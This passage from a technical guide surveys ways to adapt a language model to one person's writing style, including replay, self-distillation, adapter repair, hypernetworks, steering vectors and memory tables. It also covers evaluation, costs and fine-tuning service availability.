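They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and tested it on science and general knowledge. A KL penalty on the self-generated text almost completely prevented forgetting. So did a KL penalty on another model's public training data, but the ordinary loss on that data caused more forgetting than using no replay. This is probably because the ordinary loss made the model learn a new collection of texts, while the KL penalty only discouraged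 it from changing its predictions.

Replay also allowed fast training at a high learning rate in a smaller experiment, but it can't create spare capacity in a small, heavily trained model. Using an adapter such as LoRA doesn't remove the need for replay. When Marek and colleagues trained a model with 205 million weights on mathematics, LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more, although it is usually said to forget less.

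Dana's replay text should contain no emails, because a KL penalty on her emails would pull each sentence back towards the generic version. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) applied such a penalty to the new training texts themselves. A weak penalty made little difference, and with stronger ones the model did much worse on the new task than with ordinary fine-tuning.

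The amount of text needn't be large. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a small set of invented sentences, with a KL penalty at each update on 100 general sentences from a pool of 10,000 drawn from Wikipedia and books. Dana could use a similar pool, but she should add the original model's answers to a few hundred ordinary requests, such as comparing six venues, because Marek and colleagues tested the Llama model only on knowledge benchmarks, and fine-tuning often does more harm to long answers.

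### Self-distillation

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, train a model on its own outputs. Applied to one of Dana's emails, their method would work like this:

1. The model receives only the instruction and writes a draft.
2. A second copy of the model receives the instruction and Dana's real email as an example. It computes how probable it finds each possible next token at every point in the draft.
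3. Training moves the first copy's probabilities towards the second's. The second copy's weights slowly follow the first's.

This method never requires the model to reproduce text to which it assigns a very low probability. On a task that involved calling software tools, showing the model the example moved its outputs about half as far from the original as ordinary fine-tuning did (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26). Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned this task and two others with the method without a significant drop on general tests, while ordinary fine-tuning caused substantial losses. The method took about 2.5 times the computation and four times the training time. A 3-billion-weight model learned less with it than with ordinary fine-tuning.

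Zhu and colleagues got much worse results with self-distillation. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on recent news, it correctly answered 48% of questions about the news with ordinary fine-tuning but only 6% with self-distillation. Its general average fell from 66.0 to 60.5 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 65.1 with self-distillation, so the self-distilled model kept its old abilities mainly by learning very little. Zhu and colleagues used the same training settings for every method, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues tuned each one separately, which may explain part of the disagreement.

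Self-distillation may also work less well on newer models. The AI company Thinking Machines offers a ready-made version, and its guide, *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, warns that the method will probably work poorly on Qwen models that reason at length unless the examples are regenerated. *Denser ≠ Better* found that a related form of self-distillation caused much more forgetting than a standard kind of reinforcement learning.

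Self-distillation looks like a poor choice for style. The second copy imitates Dana through few-shot prompting, so the first copy learns from an imperfect imitation. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the method works poorly when the model has to fundamentally change how it writes. Sometimes the trained model opened with phrases like "Based on the text...", although it had been given no such text. They fixed this by leaving the first few tokens out of the loss, but that would also leave out Dana's opening, "Right, quick one", so the model wouldn't be trained on it directly.

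Gold-Conditioned Distillation, an alternative from Zhu and colleagues, suits style better. It trains on the person's real text but uses the second copy's probabilities as the target, so plausible alternatives to each word keep some of their probability. In the news test, Llama learned almost as much as with ordinary fine-tuning (46% against 48%), and its general average was 61.9 instead of 60.5, a small gain for the extra work.

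### Turning the adapter down or off

Turning the adapter down, suggested earlier for overused pet phrases, may also limit forgetting. With the strength set to s, LoRA's formula becomes:

W' = W + s(α/r)BA

When the adapter's strength s is 0, the model is exactly the original, however much damage the adapter does at full strength. This makes the loss reversible but doesn't prevent it, because at any other setting the correction contributes to every answer, including answers about chemistry. In the earlier model with two weights, half strength would give 0.82 on the old case, where the right answer is 1, and 0.30 on the new case, where the right answer is 0. Both values are halfway between those before and after training.

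Real models may not behave so neatly. *LARA* (2026) found that intermediate strengths of a different kind of adapter gave intermediate scores for predicting text, but it does not claim that the resulting behaviour is useful. The evidence from full fine-tuning conflicts. Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights, which is the same operation as turning down an adapter, repaired most of the damage in Abro and Tahir's *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026). In Prashant and colleagues' tests, it made the general loss worse, at 15.7 points for Qwen compared with 9.6 for the fine-tuned model. They picked the settings that did best on the new task, so they may have started from a more heavily trained model. Anyone who turns down an adapter should test the exact setting they plan to use.

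Switching the adapter off is more dependable. Dana can turn it off to ask a factual question and on to write an email. To answer a customer's factual question in her own style, she can use the two-step method described earlier, in which the original model answers and the adapted one rewrites the answer. Chakravorty's adapters suit the second step because they only rewrite finished paragraphs, which any other model can supply.

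### Repairing the weights

Abro and Tahir's repair can be used on a fine-tuned model that can't be retrained, because it needs only the original and fine-tuned weights. It subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and breaks the difference in each matrix into separate directions of change, each with a size. According to them, a few large directions encode the new task, and the many small ones are mostly noise from training. The method keeps directions above a cut-off, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median size, and deletes the rest. In one matrix, it kept 30 of 3,072 directions.

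They fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each and tested every resulting model on nine general benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. In the worst case, Qwen's score on school mathematics fell from 93.0% to 1.1% after training on medical questions. On average, the repair reversed 80.9% of the damage and kept 97.3% of the score on the new task. It took at most three minutes per model on one graphics card. Simply mixing the weights reversed 76.3% of the damage and kept 97.5% of the new-task score, but lost more of the incidental gains on the general benchmarks.

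This repair should do nothing for a LoRA adapter. A rank-16 adapter changes each matrix in at most 16 directions, so in a matrix with 3,072 directions the median size is zero, the cut-off is also zero, and the repair removes nothing. But Abro and Tahir also trained rank-16 adapters on the same tasks, and these avoided 85.8% of the damage while reaching 94.9% of full fine-tuning's score on the new tasks. Using an adapter from the start therefore protected the models about as well as the repair did. The repair could be risky for style, since it would delete any habit that depends on many small changes.

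*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repairs LoRA models while the adapter stays on. It adds a small network that corrects the model's hidden state just before the model predicts the next token. A gate sets the strength of the correction based on the prompt, ideally near 1 for general questions and near 0 for the adapter's own task. A separate network generates the repair by comparing the adapted and original models on 150 general prompts. This separate network must first be trained on repairs to other adapters for the same model.

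The main test covered three adapters each for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, trained on tasks such as sorting legal clauses. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the originals' average on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their scores on the new tasks. The first figure sounds better than it is, because the adapted models were already at about 82% before the repair:

| Model | Original | With adapter | Repaired |
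|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.3 | 54.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.1 | 45.3 | 51.2 |

The repair recovered about three quarters of Qwen's loss and half of Llama's. Llama's average on the three mathematics and coding tests fell from 34.7 to 5.8, and the repair raised it only to 17.2. Some repaired scores were higher than the original model's, probably because the extra network had learned from worked examples of general tasks. Part of the recovery may therefore be new learning.

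A gate that classifies requests might be useful to a company that hosts thousands of adapters. Dana can recover all the lost knowledge for a general question by switching her adapter off herself. The gate would help her most with requests that need both her style and general knowledge, but those are also the hardest to classify.

### A before-and-after test for one user

Dana can check her own adapter, with or without any of these remedies, in four steps:

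1. Collect general questions that a program can mark. Abro and Tahir took 30 from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, which makes 1,710. Add some requests for long or carefully structured answers, and some questions where the honest answer is unwelcome.
2. Give the same questions to the original model and to the adapted one with the adapter on. Have both always pick the most likely token, so that random choices don't change the answers. Count the answers that are newly wrong and those that are newly right.
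3. Compare styles on 20 emails held back from training, giving the original model a few samples in its prompt. Someone who knows Dana picks the closer draft in each pair without knowing which is which. If the two were equally good, one of them would win 15 or more of the 20 only about 4% of the time.
4. Check for memorised sentences as before, by comparing the adapted drafts with the 20 real emails. Count runs of eight or more words that also appear in the training emails but not in the instruction.

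Small question sets can't reliably reveal small losses. Suppose 6% of answers change from right to wrong and 4% from wrong to right, so accuracy drops two points. On 500 questions, those changes are 30 and 20 answers. If the adapter did no overall harm, the 50 changes would split like coin tosses, and the gap between the two counts would typically be about √50, or 7. A gap of 10 could easily be luck. On 2,000 questions, the counts would be 120 and 80, and the gap of 40 is unlikely to be luck because it is nearly three times the typical √200, or 14.

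More generally, if w is the share of answers newly wrong and r the share newly right, the number of questions needed is about

7.84 × (w + r) / (w − r)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. For a two-point drop:

| Newly wrong | Newly right | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | about 800 |
| 6% | 4% | about 2,000 |
| 10% | 8% | about 3,500 |

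Using different questions before and after would take about 6,500 each time for a model that starts at 80%.

If the test shows a real loss, Dana could add replay or lower the adapter's strength, then rerun the test. She also needs to repeat the style comparison each time, because a remedy could restore the general answers by undoing the style training, and she wouldn't see that from the general questions alone. She should use her validation emails to choose between settings and save the 20 test emails for the final choice.

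## What methods lie between prompting and fine-tuning?

Several newer methods adapt a model to one person without long samples in every prompt or a full training run per person. Each leaves the original weights unchanged or restores them after the request, so switching it off brings back the original model. Being able to restore the model doesn't show how accurate it is while the method is on. Only the developer of the memory table measured that accuracy on unrelated text.

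| Method | Worked out for each person | Stored for each person | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weightless Fine-Tuning | The model's errors on the person's texts | Tables of corrections | A score for every possible next token, and control over how the model runs |
| Generated adapter | One pass over a few texts | An adapter | The model's weights, and texts by thousands of other people |
| Steering vector | How the person's texts differ from neutral versions | A list of numbers for each layer used | Access to the model's hidden states |
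| Shared adapter parts | Eight numbers | Those numbers and a summary of past texts | The model's weights, and texts by other people |
| Memory table | A few table rows for each fact | The rows | A model built with such a table |

### Weightless Fine-Tuning

Fine-tuning affects a model's writing only by changing the probability of each next token. Weightless Fine-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in August 2026, estimates that change and applies it directly.

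A model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities. The method goes through the person's texts and computes the model's error at each position s:

r(s) = (1 for the person's actual next token, 0 for every other token) − the model's probabilities

If Dana wrote "Right" where the model gave it a probability of 0.02, the error is +0.98 for "Right" and slightly negative for the other tokens. When the model writes a new email, the method carries those errors over to the scores at the new position t:

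new scores(t) = old scores(t) + η Σ M(t, s) r(s)

The sum runs over the positions in Dana's old texts, and η sets the step size. M(t, s) determines how an error at position s affects the scores at position t. For example, an error at the opening of an old email should strongly affect the opening of a new one but barely affect the middle of a sentence about invoices.

In fine-tuning, a correction made in one context carries over to others through the shared weights. To estimate this carry-over, M, without training, Zhang and colleagues use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the model. They run the model ten times on the old and new texts, switching off the same parts for both texts each time, and measure which scores rise and fall together. If a dropout pattern that raises the score of "Right" by 1 in the old email typically raises it by 0.5 in the new one, about half of the correction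 carries over. The method applies 400 small corrections, recomputing the errors as it goes.

On three LaMP writing tasks, the method averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 0.335 with Qwen3-8B and 0.287 with Llama-3.1-8B, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning (0.321 and 0.259). Fine-tuning did better on paper titles with Qwen. When the researchers replaced M with a version that carried every error over unchanged, Qwen's average fell to 0.277, about the same as prompting.

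Two people also compared 50 pairs of outputs without knowing which method had produced which. On average, they thought Weightless Fine-Tuning matched the author's style better in 31 pairs. Coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the method beats fine-tuning, though it suggests the two are close.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the method needs less than 7% of the computation of fine-tuning to reach a similar score. Their calculation leaves out the forward passes through the texts, which both methods require. Including them, on the study's own assumptions, raises the figure to about 10%, which is still low. But the method also runs the model ten times for every token it writes. By a rough count, this extra computation would cancel the savings after about 600 emails for someone like Dana.

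The method stores corrections rather than new weights. With the study's settings, the corrections for one training text come to about 30 million numbers, more than many adapters contain. Adding the stored tables together would reduce this to about 1.5 million without changing the output.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the method needs only the model's output scores, not its weights. But commercial services rarely return a score for every token or let customers switch on dropout, so a user would probably have to run an open model. Zhang and colleagues also argue that leaving the weights unchanged protects the model's performance on other tasks, but they didn't test this. If the method imitates fine-tuning well, it may also reproduce fine-tuning's mistakes. In an example with one author, it changed the scores of ten leading tokens much as a step of real fine-tuning did, with a cosine similarity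 of 0.875 (1 would mean the same direction).

### Networks that generate adapters

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. Augenstein, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization*, used one to make personal adapters on a phone, where ordinary fine-tuning takes too much memory. It works as follows:

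1. The phone's language model reads eight examples of the user's writing and condenses them into one list of numbers.
2. A set of small networks turns that list into the A and B matrices of a LoRA adapter.
3. The phone keeps the adapter and can delete the small networks.

The developers train the hypernetwork beforehand on texts from roughly 10,000 to 15,000 other people, depending on the task, and nothing is trained on the phone. At each training step, the hypernetwork generates an adapter from some of one person's texts, and training adjusts the hypernetwork so that the adapted model does better on that person's other texts.

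The table shows ROUGE-1 scores for Gemma 3 1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. All four versions had already learned the task from other people's texts.

| Task | No personal data | Samples in the prompt | Adapter trained per user | Generated adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 0.334 | 0.338 | 0.335 | 0.348 |
| Reddit posts | 0.269 | 0.267 | 0.269 | 0.282 |
| Paper titles | 0.419 | 0.417 | 0.419 | 0.423 |

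The generated adapters scored best on all three tasks, but each per-user adapter was trained on only eight examples for two steps. That may be realistic for a phone, but it is far less training than Panza used.

The generated adapters did depend on the user's texts. When the researchers generated them from another person's examples, the score for reviews fell to 0.331, below the version with no personal data. It's less clear that the adapters captured style. For 63% of reviewers and 95% of Reddit users, the model with the generated adapter predicted the person's actual words no better than the version with no personal data. Samples in the prompt improved those predictions for 99% of users. The hypernetwork had learned partly from the output of a prompted model. A version trained without that model improved the predictions for about 90% of users on both tasks, with slightly smaller gains in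 ROUGE.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, tried the same approach on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B. Their system generates an adapter from a summary of the user's history and two retrieved texts, which they report is 33 times faster than training one as OPPU does. On six writing tasks, it averaged a ROUGE-1 score of 0.322, against 0.301 for OPPU and 0.312 for the best prompting method. Most of the lead came from tweets, without which the generated adapters and the best prompting method tie at 0.299.

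A hypernetwork's results also depend on the people it learned from. Tan and colleagues found that a more varied group of training users improved the results, but a larger one barely helped. Augenstein and colleagues expect the method to work poorly for unusual people, and think only real fine-tuning would help them much. This is a serious drawback for matching style, because unusual habits are a large part of what makes someone's writing recognisable.

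Neither study tested whether the adapted models kept their general knowledge. There is no obvious reason to expect a generated adapter to preserve that knowledge better than a trained one.

### Steering vectors

*From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) describes steering as adding a fixed vector v to a layer's hidden state h:

h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength. To get a vector for Dana, a program could take her email about the marquee and have the model write a neutral email with the same content. It would then average the hidden states over each email and subtract the neutral average from Dana's. Because both emails say the same thing, most of the content should cancel out and leave the style.

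One vector may be too crude for a whole writing style. The system in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* stores several vectors for each user, with a global one for stable habits and local ones for habits that depend on context. *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* builds separate vectors for tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. For each vector, the model rewrites the person's text with the opposite quality, such as literal instead of figurative. The vectors had much in common but conflicted in other parts, so averaging them cancelled some of the style. The method therefore gives more weight to components that are large and agree across the vectors.

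It also sets the strength separately for each text, raising it until the output starts to repeat itself or fails to end, then lowering it. With Qwen3-4B, the method beat two single-vector methods on all three embedding measures of style. Plain prompting with samples also got high style scores, but the researchers discounted them because the model had copied wording from the samples.

Two networks in Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, need only three abstracts by a scientist. One predicts a steering vector for each layer and the other generates an adapter. The adapted model then writes an abstract from an outline of a new paper. A classifier picked the likeliest author of each result, and a judging model compared it with the real abstract. These are the results for 328 authors who were new to both networks:

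| Method | Right author picked | Preferred to the real abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No personal data | 22.9% | 97.4% |
| Three abstracts in the prompt | 18.3% | 90.2% |
| One adapter for all authors, plus three abstracts in the prompt | 37.5% | 39.0% |
| Computed steering vector | 26.2% | 95.1% |
| Predicted steering vector | 28.4% | 87.5% |
| Generated adapter | 31.4% | 95.5% |
| Real abstracts | 41.5% | – |

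The classifier got 22.9% right without any personal data because scientists tend to stick to their subjects. Predicted vectors added 5.5 points and generated adapters 8.5. The adapter shared by all authors added the most, but its abstracts were often repetitive. The judging model's bias toward machine-written text inflates the last column, so only the differences between methods mean much. The study left out private adapters because each author had too few abstracts to train one.

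Popp and colleagues note that the gains may not be personal. They didn't test whether one author's vector works just as well for another, so the vectors may only have made the abstracts more like human writing in general. The computed and predicted vectors pointed in almost unrelated directions but scored about the same, which would fit either explanation.

Steering vectors are small, with those for three layers of this model totaling 7,680 numbers, or about 15 kilobytes. They are also easy to misuse. In a separate test, adding the computed vectors at three middle layers gave 36% accuracy, while adding them at all 36 layers gave 2.5%.

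Steering needs access to the hidden states, which rules out most commercial services. Predicting the vectors also requires a training population, here 203 authors. The two studies that report results checked whether the output kept its meaning or stayed on topic, but neither tested general knowledge. A steering vector shifts the hidden state by the same amount whatever the model is writing about, so it could disturb factual answers as well as change tone.

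### Adapters built from shared parts

Sui and colleagues, who found that private adapters have much in common, built a system called LINEUP to exploit this. It stores 32 small adapters that all users share. A summary of the person's history narrows the choice, and the current request helps to pick four and set their weights:

W' = W + w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄

where each F is the change that one shared adapter makes to the matrix W. The system then corrects the hidden states:

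h' = h + Vc

V contains eight directions shared across people, and c contains one person's eight weights, so the steering vector Vc is a weighted sum of those directions. Each new person requires training only c, which takes ten steps.

The eight numbers take up 16 bytes, compared with 8.39 megabytes for an OPPU adapter. The 16 bytes don't include the summary of the person's history, which is only 256 numbers. The shared parts take up another 151 megabytes, so the system needs less storage than OPPU once it has 17 users.

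LINEUP also beat OPPU on longer texts, with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.402 against 0.346 on product reviews and 0.289 against 0.260 on Reddit posts. But little of its advantage seems to come from being fitted to the individual. On paper titles, the shared adapters alone scored 0.549, more than OPPU's 0.535, and the eight fitted numbers raised this to 0.564. On headlines, the system scored 0.219 with one of the journalist's earlier articles and 0.222 with the full history, which averaged 270 articles, so most of its performance there must have come from other journalists' writing.

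This makes LINEUP attractive to a company with many users and short, predictable tasks. It needs the model's weights and a group of people to train on, which ranged from 274 to almost 20,000 on the LaMP tasks. Sui and colleagues reported scores only on the personal tasks and did not measure whether the model lost general knowledge.

### Li's memory table

In *User as Engram*, Bojie Li proposed a way to store personal facts without the severe damage that per-user adapters did to a small model in the same study. The method uses Engram, a type of model with a large lookup table alongside its ordinary weights. At certain layers, a fixed formula turns the last few tokens into row numbers in the table, and the model adds the contents of those rows to its hidden state.

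Storing a fact means changing about 16 rows. To store the name of Dana's usual florist, Petal & Stem, the program finds the rows for the last few words of "My usual florist is" and adjusts them until the model continues with "Petal & Stem". The model almost never uses those rows for other text. A server can load one user's rows for a request and restore the originals afterwards. 100 facts take up about 88 kilobytes.

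Li measured the effect on ordinary web text unrelated to the 20 test users. The stored facts raised the model's loss by 0.00005 bits per byte, compared with 1.784 for the per-user adapters. This is strong evidence of retention and the only direct measurement of it among the methods in this section, but it tests how well the model predicts text, not how well it answers questions.

The table only stores facts, so Li added an adapter, shared by all users, that was trained to answer questions from given facts. The table and shared adapter together answered 44% of indirect questions, compared with 6% for per-user adapters. But the shared adapter makes the model somewhat worse on unrelated text.

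The table also depends on exact wording. If Dana writes "The florist I like is" instead, the model misses the fact unless someone has stored that wording too. The model got 13% right on questions that required joining two stored facts and didn't end in the words that trigger the second. With 1,000 facts stored for one user, its first choice of token was right only 35% of the time. Li also had to train the models from scratch, because no trained Engram models were publicly available.

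Facts and names suit the table because a short phrase, such as "my usual florist is", calls for one particular answer. Style usually has no such trigger. Choices such as keeping sentences under twelve words, or explaining what caused a problem before saying what has been done about it, arise throughout an email and depend on what it is about. The table could store "Right, quick one" as the continuation of whatever marks the start of an email, but its lookup uses only the last few tokens, so it would push the model towards the same breezy opening even in an email about the caterer cancelling.

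## When is adapting a model to one person worth the cost?

For most people, including a few writing samples in the prompt is worth the effort, but fine-tuning isn't. The training run can cost less than a dollar, but it takes hours to prepare the texts, test the result and start again when the provider retires the model. Fine-tuning makes more sense for someone who writes a great deal to people who know them well, or relies on a device to speak.

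### Do users save time?

There is little evidence that personalised drafts save time. The six people who tried Panza rated its drafts as more useful than a prompted model's, but the study didn't time them. *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an email tool that reuses approaches that worked in a user's earlier emails. The tool was more efficient than a standard chat interface, both at first and with repeated use, and users were more satisfied with it. But it also has finer controls for editing and exploring tone, so the personal data may explain only part of the gain.

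Fewer edits don't necessarily mean less work. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) compared a baseline group with writers who got AI help based on passages they had highlighted while reading. The writers with personalized help made 588 edits on average, compared with 1,847 in the baseline group, but the study found no significant difference in writing time. They also wrote shorter drafts and felt less ownership of them. Highlights show what interests a person rather than how they write, so this is only indirect evidence about style.

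Matching a writer's style seems to strengthen their sense that AI-assisted text is their own. In *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026), 176 people wrote an email alone, and a proposal and a cover letter with an AI that suggested one sentence at a time. The suggestions made the work feel easier, by about 0.9 points, but lowered the writers' sense of ownership by 0.85 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. Some of that drop may come from comparing different kinds of document. Half the writers got suggestions based on a short sample of their own prose, which raised their sense of ownership by about 0.43 points and their use of the AI's text by about five percentage points. These gains came from a short sample, so they aren't an argument for fine-tuning.

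Many people may be content without personalisation. The 81 participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* edited generic AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows, to sound like themselves. Measured with LUAR, the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to the participants' own. Yet the participants thought these texts represented their style as well as the ones they had written alone did. Someone who can't tell the difference has little reason to adapt a model to their style, unless their readers would notice it.

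### Do recipients notice?

Recipients who know the writer often do. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *IMPersona*, had 114 people chat for three minutes with someone they knew or with a model imitating that person, then decide which it was. The models imitated 12 people in all, and the ones in this table could also look up memories from the person's old messages:

| Who was chatting | Judged to be the real person |
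|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

Fine-tuning on the full history clearly helped, though the prompted models saw only one excerpt of 15 to 38 messages. Participants also knew they might be talking to a machine, which made them more suspicious than people reading ordinary email. They rejected the real person 29% of the time.

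Strangers are much easier to satisfy than friends. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to build several imitations with Qwen2.5-7B. Seven friends and five strangers ranked the imitations' replies and the volunteer's real ones by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. The friends most often ranked the real replies first. The strangers, who had only a basic profile of the volunteer, ranked replies from a model without fine-tuning above the real ones.

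Among the friends, a fine-tuned model beat one that only retrieved old messages in 61% of comparisons, and a model that did both beat retrieval alone in 69%. Fine-tuning helped most with small talk, and retrieval helped most with questions about opinions. The study covers only one volunteer and a small model, but it suggests that the audience matters. If Dana writes mainly to customers who have never met her, a closer match to her style may be worth very little.

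A prompted model can sometimes fool friends too. In *Who are you?*, 20 friends of one researcher chatted with him and with an imitation that used Gemini 1.5 Pro, his old messages and a description of his style. Seven mistook the imitation for him. In another round, seven out of ten picked the imitation over a friend who was pretending to be him. With so few people, neither result can be distinguished from guessing. Some participants complained that the imitation used too many emojis, and one that it used a favourite phrase too early in the conversation.

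### What it costs

One argument for fine-tuning is that it saves sending samples with every request. The number of messages needed to repay the training is:

break-even messages = training cost ÷ (sample tokens × price per input token)

Suppose training costs $80, the samples take up 2,000 tokens, and input costs $1 per million tokens. The samples then cost $0.002 per message, so training breaks even after 40,000 messages. Many services charge less for cached input, which is text they have recently processed and stored. If cached input costs a tenth as much, breaking even takes 400,000 messages.

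But $80 is far too high for a few dozen emails. Thinking Machines Lab's *Models & Pricing* lists current prices for Tinker, a service that trains LoRA adapters on open models. Suppose Dana has 75 emails, each about 200 tokens long with its instruction, and trains for five epochs. That makes 75,000 training tokens. With 2,000 tokens of samples as the alternative, the results for three of the models are:

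| Model | Training run | Samples, per message | Break-even | Break-even, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | $0.03 | $0.0004 | 85 messages | 423 messages |
| Inkling (975 billion weights) | $0.42 | $0.0037 | 113 messages | 563 messages |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro (2.8 trillion weights) | $2.40 | $0.012 | 200 messages | 1,000 messages |

Counting only computing costs, training pays for itself within months for someone who sends several emails a day. But over 1,000 emails, Dana would save less than $10 even with the most expensive of the three models, and storing the adapter costs extra.

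Dana's own time costs much more. If she spends three hours cleaning emails, checking training pairs and comparing drafts, and values her time at $30 an hour, the cost rises by $90. The break-even point rises to 7,700 messages with Kimi-K3.1-Pro and about 231,000 with Qwen3-8B. Savings on samples are unlikely to cover that for one person, so fine-tuning has to save editing time to be worthwhile. If an adapted draft needs 20 seconds less editing than a prompted one, she recovers the three hours after 540 emails. None of the studies above measured this difference, so she would have to time herself editing a few dozen drafts.

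Fine-tuning can save more money when it replaces a long prompt. The imitation in *Who are you?* used about 31,000 tokens per request, including 25,000 tokens of old messages, and each request cost 3.9 cents. An $80 training run would pay for itself after about 2,050 requests if it replaced the whole prompt. It probably wouldn't replace all of it, because many of the old messages supply facts.

The cost of training on a large archive is noticeable but not large. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, fine-tuning GPT-4o on a novelist's complete works and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The price was $25 per million training tokens plus $3 for the generated text, so the median author's books came to about 3.1 million training tokens. Training on that many tokens would cost about $17 with Inkling on Tinker, though Inkling may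 not imitate novelists as well. The paper compares its costs with what its expert writers would charge for a novel-length manuscript, but leaves out the labour of turning raw passages into a book.

Training at home costs almost nothing if the user already has the hardware. A graphics card that draws 350 watts for an hour uses about 7 cents of electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, and Panza's training took less than an hour.

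A phone can now train an adapter too. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, did this for a model with 3 billion weights on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training on a history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a full battery charge. The phone heated up and slowed to about half its initial speed, and the app had to stay open with the screen on. At the rates they measured, training on Dana's 75,000 tokens would take about 14 minutes and use 5% of a charge.

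The results are less encouraging for style. Adapters trained on the phone raised accuracy at predicting how users would tag films from 37% to 49%, with much bigger gains for the eight people who had at least 100 records. But when Geyko and colleagues trained adapters for writing tasks on a server, ROUGE-1 rose by only 0.001 for headlines and fell slightly for tweets and paper titles.

### Where fine-tuning is available, and for how long

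OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never used it lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can't start training jobs after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models.

A provider can retire a fine-tuned model fairly soon after it is made. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, which was released in April 2025, so none of them could last much more than 18 months. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model.

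Open models are now the main alternative. Tinker has added more than 20 models since its launch in 2025, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026). W&B also trains LoRA adapters and doesn't charge for training during its public preview. Alibaba Cloud's service for Qwen models charges for every training token in every epoch, according to its *Model training and deployment pricing*. Google and Anthropic have offered fine-tuning of some models through cloud platforms in the past. Those offers change quickly, so anyone who wants to use Gemini or Claude will need to check the platform's current list.

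Services that offer open models also retire them. In June 2026 Tinker dropped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model behind the best imitations in *IMPersona*, and more than a dozen other models. But anyone can download an open model's weights, so if Dana has also saved her adapter, she can move the model and adapter to another service or her own computer.

Otherwise she has to train again on a newer model, because an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. Retraining takes little work if she has kept her cleaned training pairs, and most of that work is repeating the before-and-after test, since the new model may need different settings. She would also want to add recent emails. Guo and colleagues found that their imitation improved as they included older messages, up to about eight years' worth, and then got slightly worse.

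Prompts need some upkeep too. The imitation in *Who are you?* can't be rerun, partly because Google has retired the model. But the prompt template is published, and anyone can try it in a newer model straight away.

### A stronger model with samples, or a weaker one with training

Users have mostly had to choose between prompting a leading commercial model and fine-tuning a small open one. On style alone, the small model often did better. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on a person's full history, beat three much stronger models in *IMPersona*, and a small Mistral trained with DITTO beat prompted GPT-4 in the study with 16 people. But the strong models in those tests dated from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may imitate better.

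The small model has other weaknesses. In *IMPersona*, the fine-tuned models were more likely to change the subject or switch opinions in the middle of a conversation. Emails also often need more than the right tone. If a customer sends a confusing complaint about three invoices, Dana needs a model that can work out what went wrong, even if she has to fix the tone afterward, because that is easier than finding an error in a well-written reply.

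Fine-tuning itself may do little further harm. Few studies have tested this, but Nicolicioiu and colleagues ran six standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning on models fine-tuned on people's emails. The original Llama-3-8B averaged 66.9, the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions 66.7, and the version with their preferred adapter, RoSA, 65.8. On MMLU alone, scores fell from 67.1 to between 65.3 and 65.6. These averages can hide questions that a model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong, and five of the six benchmarks are multiple choice. Still, the results support the guess that brief fine-tuning on one person's emails causes little loss of knowledge.

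Heavier training on personal messages has noticeably degraded some models. Guo and colleagues used LoRA because full fine-tuning on ten years of messages made their model substantially worse. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2025) rejected a Gemma model because its sentences became much less coherent after they fine-tuned it on one man's conversations.

Very large open models reduce the need to choose between a strong model and an adapted one, since Tinker can train an adapter for Kimi-K3.1-Pro for a couple of dollars. Running the model costs more because it always reasons before it answers, and a short email with 1,000 tokens of reasoning would cost about 3 cents. The studies of ordinary people's writing used much smaller models, so it isn't clear how much better an adapter on this one would match a person's style. It is cheaper to have a strong model write the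 content and a small adapted model restyle it.

### What happens to the data

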